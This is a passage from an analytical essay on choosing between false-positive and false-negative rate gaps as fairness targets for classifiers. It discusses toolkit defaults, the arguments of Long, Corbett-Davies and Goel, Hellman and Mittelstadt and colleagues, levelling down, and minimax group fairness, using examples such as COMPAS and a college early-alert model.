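Two other methods designated the smallest group as disadvantaged. For residency, this was international students, and the methods gave more of them the supposedly favorable label, predicted success. One method raised the international FPR from 0.563 to 0.773. McConvey and colleagues call this a correction aimed at an already advantaged group, because the model already predicted success for more international students. But international students were the worse-off group by the error the researchers consider more serious. The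 methods were right to treat them as disadvantaged, but predicting success for more of them was the wrong correction, because a struggling student who is predicted to succeed loses the chance of help.

A method that forced the same share of positive labels in every group had the opposite effect. It reduced the FPR to about 0.12 for both women and men, so it nearly closed the gap in the more harmful error and found many more struggling students. But it flagged about half of all students. The researchers estimate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The baseline flagged between 8% and 25% of students, which the researchers consider realistic.

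The six methods moved errors between groups but did not consistently reduce the disparities. The replica's predictions may differ from the vendor's, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the system the college uses. But the mistakes about which label helps and which group needs protecting could happen anywhere.

### Toolkit settings

A toolkit's default settings can determine the target before anyone has discussed harm. In Fairlearn, the user chooses the constraint, but AIF360's version of the method of Pleiss and colleagues has a setting for the FPR, the FNR or a weighted combination of the two, which is the default. A user who wants to protect a particular group of people therefore has to change the setting.

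Measurement settings can also change which error rate appears to have the larger gap. Fairlearn's equalized-odds score keeps only the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. For women and men at the Ontario college, the score would be 0.155 and come from the FPR. Including students of unknown gender would raise it to 0.30, and it would then come from the TPR, because of 18 people. Someone who constrained the TPR for that reason would repeat the mistake that hid about 3,400 struggling students.

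Aequitas reports each measure separately, as a ratio to a reference group. A user can set the range that counts as fair, for example from 0.8 to 1.25. On Amsterdam's original model, the wrongly flagged share would fail that test with a ratio of 1.29, but its difference of four percentage points would pass a tolerance of 0.05. Even after an organization has chosen which error rate to equalize, the choice between ratios and differences can change whether a model passes.

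All three toolkits can report each group's rates, but none can tell the engineer which error hurts people more.

### When both errors do harm

The punitive–assistive rule works best when one error does little harm, as in Los Angeles. In many decisions, both errors can do harm. In Amsterdam, a false positive meant an intrusive investigation, but a false negative could also hurt the applicant. The Algorithm Register lists preventing debt as one of the model's purposes, since some residents receive benefits they are not entitled to. At the Ontario college, a student who is missed loses help, and one who is wrongly flagged may feel singled out.

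When both kinds of error hurt people, equalized odds is the natural target, because constraining one error rate does not limit the gap in the other. In Zafar and colleagues' third synthetic dataset, constraining the FNR alone more than doubled the FPR gap, which in these cases would shift the unfairness from one set of people to another.

The main argument against equalized odds is the loss in model performance, which was large in the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues. An organization can reduce this loss by allowing a different maximum gap for each error rate, such as 0.02 for the more harmful error and 0.05 for the other. It can also start by limiting only the gap in the more harmful error, then add the second limit if the other gap is still too large.

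Equalized odds permits high error rates as long as they are equal across groups. An organization that cares about missed students or wrongly accused applicants should therefore also set a maximum for the relevant error rate.

### Combining harm with the measured gaps

An organization that has decided which error is more harmful can use the baseline gaps to predict what a constraint would do:

| | The other error's gap is large | The other error's gap is near zero |
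|---|---|---|
| **The more harmful error's gap is large** | Constrain the more harmful error. Opposite signs: the other gap will probably narrow too (COMPAS). Same sign: it may widen, so limit both (Zafar and colleagues' third dataset). | Constrain the more harmful error, and check whether the other gap opens (the first invented lender). |
| **The more harmful error's gap is near zero** | Constraining the more harmful error changes nothing for now. Constrain the other error only if it also hurts people (the bar-exam data, if the main harm is wrongly predicting failure). | Neither constraint changes much (the credit-card data). Leave the classifier alone and measure again after any update. |

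A gap counts as near zero only if its whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. It also shouldn't be small just because the error rates are at a floor or ceiling, as with the FNRs in Los Angeles.

People are most likely to choose badly in the lower left cell. Suppose a law school uses the bar-exam classifier to advise students on whether to take the exam. The school decides that the worst error is a false negative, which would discourage a student who would have passed. The baseline's FNR gap between racial groups is only 0.02, but its FPR gap is 0.16, so an engineer who wants to demonstrate a fairness method has an obvious reason to constrain the FPR gap instead.

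The size of the gap shows that an FPR constraint would change the classifier, but not that the change would help anyone. To justify that switch, the school would need to show that false positives also hurt students, perhaps because those it wrongly encourages spend months and borrow money preparing for an exam they fail. If false positives do cause harm, the school should constrain the FPR and keep the FNR constraint as a safeguard. Otherwise, it can leave the classifier unchanged and report the small FNR gap as a property of the baseline, not the result of a fairness method.

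## Objections to using either gap as the target

An organization that picks a gap by asking which error does more harm assumes that closing the gap is worthwhile. The philosopher Robert Long disputes this, arguing that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves and that a parallel argument applies to FNRs. Other critics accept that error rates matter but object to targeting the difference between groups. An engineer can shrink that difference by making people worse off, and two equal rates can both be far too high.

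### Long's two discussion sections

In Long's example, a teacher grades final papers from two discussion sections with the same rubric. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, but the teacher sometimes misjudges. The positive label is a B, which is bad for the student. Long gives the false-positive rates, and the false-negative rates follow from his counts.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
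| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that are wrong | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in section 2 as in section 1. Long answers that 20% of the Bs are wrong in both sections, so Filbert would have faced the same risk in section 1 and has no reason to wish he had been there. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 (25%) were wrong, section 1 would still have the lower FPR (15%), but Filbert should then prefer section 2.

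Long turns this into a general argument:

1. A higher FPR gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first step is the weakest. Bs are equally reliable in the two sections, but 90% of As are right in section 1 and only 60% in section 2. If the teacher misjudged every A paper with the same probability, the FPRs would be equal, so something else must explain the difference. Perhaps the A papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section and Long would be right. Or perhaps reading so many weak papers in section 2 made the teacher suspicious of the good ones, in which case Filbert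 would have done better in section 1. Long stipulates that the procedure is the same in both sections, but an auditor who has only the error rates can't tell whether it is.

His caving example is more convincing because the cause is known. The men have longer strides, and the same cut-off applies to everyone. To equalize the FPRs, the organizer would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

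Long suspects that equal FPRs appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose the organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for the trip but has only 120 places. In a fair lottery, each person has a 20% chance of being excluded (Long prints 25%), so on average the lottery excludes the same share of men and women. But this lottery requires knowing who deserves a place, and an organizer who has only stride lengths doesn't know that.

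He also considers a city that uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize FPRs, the city would have to raise the threshold for black defendants or lower it for white ones. The punitive–assistive rule would switch the target to the FNR, since a positive label now helps. But closing that gap would still move the thresholds in the same directions, because COMPAS misses a larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones.

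Long adds in a footnote that there is no clear reason to prefer equal FPRs to equal FNRs, and that achieving both is usually impossible. The difference in harm is one possible reason, but Long would account for harm when setting the threshold. If detention is worse for black defendants and their communities, that can justify a higher threshold for them, whatever the base rates are. The FPR can matter indirectly, because each further wrongful detention may do more damage in a community that already has many harmless people in jail.

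### Why error rates depend on the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They apply a single threshold, set where the benefit of detaining someone equals the cost, to the best available estimate of each person's risk. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people near the threshold. The FPR also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

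The paper illustrates this with the COMPAS data, in which 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. Suppose detaining a person does a quarter as much harm as preventing a violent crime does good, so that the best threshold is a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalize the FPRs is then to set the threshold at 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants face too strict a threshold fits only this order.) A court using these thresholds would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk, and both decisions would do more harm than good under the assumption above.

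Hardt and colleagues had argued that error-rate constraints encourage designers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the predictions were already slightly better for black defendants. When they randomly paired a reoffender with a non-reoffender of the same race, the reoffender had the higher score in 76% of black pairs and 75% of white pairs. They then made the predictions for black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk defendants and giving everyone in the merged group its average score. This moved people below the threshold, and the FPRs became equal when the 76% had fallen to 57%. Random guessing would give 50%.

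A gap can also close when police behavior gets worse. ProPublica counted 805 false positives among 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend. If police arrested about 1,640 more black people for minor drug offenses, and all of them got low scores and never reoffended, the black FPR would fall from 45% to the white rate of 23.5%, even though no other defendant would be treated any better.

But a single threshold does not guarantee fairness either, as another of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples shows. A bank scores applicants only by zip code, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can then apply one threshold to everyone and still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-default areas. With repayment as the positive class, those refusals would raise the black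 FNR. The problem comes from ignoring individual financial information, but an auditor might never look for that cause without the FNR gap. The first invented lender's gap of −0.20 could have the same cause.

### Hellman's defense of error rates as a warning

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates but does not define fairness as equal error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equally reliable labels bear on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns what the judge should do, which depends on how bad each error is. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person.

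Hellman compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR across groups. On COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the tool's designers worried more about missing reoffenders than about false alarms when the defendant was black, and the reverse when the defendant was white.

Hellman, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, concedes that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives don't prove that two groups were held to different standards. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with unchanged standards would produce a very different ratio from the usual one. Unequal ratios are still a reason to investigate, especially when one group has a history of mistreatment. The data may be biased, as arrest records can be, or the data may be accurate but the algorithm may compound an earlier injustice. For example,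 if black children went to worse schools and left early, a tool that treats leaving school early as a sign of risk would lead to worse treatment of them as adults because of that earlier unfairness.

All of these authors would investigate a large gap. Long calls unequal FPRs a frequent symptom of underlying unfairness. They disagree about what to do if the data turn out to be accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying real patterns, whereas Hellman still sees a reason to hesitate before using such an algorithm.

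They also disagree about whose interests count. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lenient threshold for black defendants can harm black communities, because most victims of violent crime know their attackers. Hellman, answering a similar argument by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, imagines an exam that gives too many well-prepared men low grades. Men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but this does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The analogy is good but limited, because a court still has to weigh the safety of potential victims, even if their safety cannot make up for unfairness to defendants.

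Even Hellman does not recommend equalizing the rates with separate cut-offs for each group, which she thinks US law forbids when the groups are races. She prefers making predictions more accurate, for example by letting the algorithm use race to decide which other facts are informative. Housing instability might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. Courts could also make errors less harmful by responding to a high score with support instead of jail.

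Her ratio is a poor guide to which gap to constrain. For the first invented lender, it is 0.50 in group A and about 0.23 in group B, but you can't tell from those values that almost all of the difference is in the FNR. Two groups would have the same ratio even if one had an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20 and the other had rates three times as high.

### Levelling down and minimum rates

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that engineers can narrow a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Engineers can relabel some borderline Black patients as high-risk, which leads to more unnecessary scans but also finds more cancers. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the engineers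 can still narrow the gap by relabeling borderline white patients as low-risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

Either change helps satisfy a parity constraint, and the most accurate way to satisfy one usually combines them, as the lender's optimal thresholds do. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult, equalizing TPRs lowered the men's TPR, and equalizing true negative rates (one minus the FPR) lowered the women's true negative rate. But a lower rate does not always make people worse off. On Adult, a lower true negative rate for women means that more low-earning women get the favorable label.

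Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down, or closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, can serve a larger purpose. A county in Oregon once suspended all marriage licenses while courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and supporters of those couples welcomed it. But when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them instead. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that engineers rarely consider what purpose levelling down would serve, and that reports listing only the gap don't show who was made worse off.

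Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group's recall, or another rate, to reach a set level. Nothing is gained by lowering the better-off group's rate. For the first invented lender, the results depend on which rate it limits:

| Requirement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FNR gap within 0.02 | May get worse | May improve |
| TPR of at least 0.80 | Already meets it | Must rise from 0.60 |
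| FPR gap within 0.02 | No change | No change |
| FPR of at most 0.10 | Already meets it | Already meets it |
| FPR of at most 0.05 | Must fall from 0.10 | Must fall from 0.09 |

A minimum standard can affect only the worse-off group when the gap is large, but it usually affects both groups or neither when the gap is near zero. The lender's small FPR gap already satisfies a parity constraint, but if the lender thinks an FPR of 10% is too high, a limit of 5% would still require lowering it.

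Minimum rates have drawbacks too. In the earlier calculation, raising group B's TPR to 0.80 more than doubles the number of defaulters approved. The lender also cannot combine that minimum with an FPR limit of 0.05, because even group A's score doesn't separate repayers from defaulters well enough. A lender can always satisfy parity by refusing everybody, but it may be unable to meet a minimum TPR and an FPR limit together. If so, it at least learns that it needs a better score.

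Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult dataset by adjusting each group's threshold. As they raised the minimum share of positive labels, the women's share rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. This typically reduced accuracy more than a parity constraint that left the same gap. They plotted results only for the training data and had too few high earners to draw a clear curve for the TPR, so the experiment provides little evidence about closing FNR gaps on new people.

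When places are limited, some levelling down may be unavoidable. The Los Angeles programme had only 150 places, so giving more to one group meant giving fewer to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow such losses when they are necessary to help a worse-off group, and suggest adding resources where possible.

### Limits on the highest group rate

A gap can be near zero at any error rate. At the Ontario college, the FPR gap between students aged 25 to 35 and those over 35 was within a tolerance of 0.05, yet the model missed more than 60% of the struggling students in both groups.

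The same error rate can be acceptable in one group and not in another. The first invented lender approves about a tenth of defaulters in both groups. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, lending to group A earns the equivalent of 300 repaid loans, while lending to group B loses the equivalent of 24.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimize the highest error rate of any group instead of the difference between groups. Doing this directly doesn't work for FPRs, because a classifier that never gives a positive label has an FPR of zero in every group. For FPRs and FNRs, they set a cap, γ, and look for the classifier with the lowest total error among those that keep every group's rate at or below γ.

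To cap the FPR, the algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier and increases the weight on the negatives of any group whose FPR is above the cap. The final classifier chooses at random among all the trained models. Unlike OmniFair, which lowers the weights in one group as it raises them in the other, this algorithm never lowers a weight below its starting value. The better-off group's FPR can still rise, because the groups share one model.

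On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the classifier with the lowest total error had an FPR of about 0.37 in its worst group. With that FPR capped at 0.05, total error was 0.39, and with a cap of zero it was 0.44, about the same as predicting that nobody will reoffend.

Diana and colleagues present an error of 0.39 as acceptable for such a strict cap, but the classifier misses roughly four-fifths of reoffenders. False positives can account for only about three percentage points of the error, so the rest must be missed reoffenders. A court that cares mostly about wrongful detention might accept this, but it should see the FNR first. These results also come from the training data, so the rates could exceed the cap on new defendants.

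Another COMPAS experiment measured total error instead of the FPR. The minimax classifier's error was between about 0.295 and 0.325 in every group. An algorithm that equalized the groups' errors raised them all to 0.38 or 0.39, so every group was worse off. The equality requirement probably does not explain the whole increase. Diana and colleagues note that one can equalize errors by starting from the minimax solution and raising the error of the better-off groups. If the classifier can treat the groups separately, this should give an error of about 0.325 everywhere. That would still be levelling down, but the worst-off group's error would not rise.

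Capping each group's error rate also limits the gap, since the gap can't exceed the higher rate. Limiting only the gap allows both rates to be high. However, a cap can still leave one group with an FPR of 5% and another with 1%. An organization that considers this unfair has to compare the groups' rates as well as cap them.
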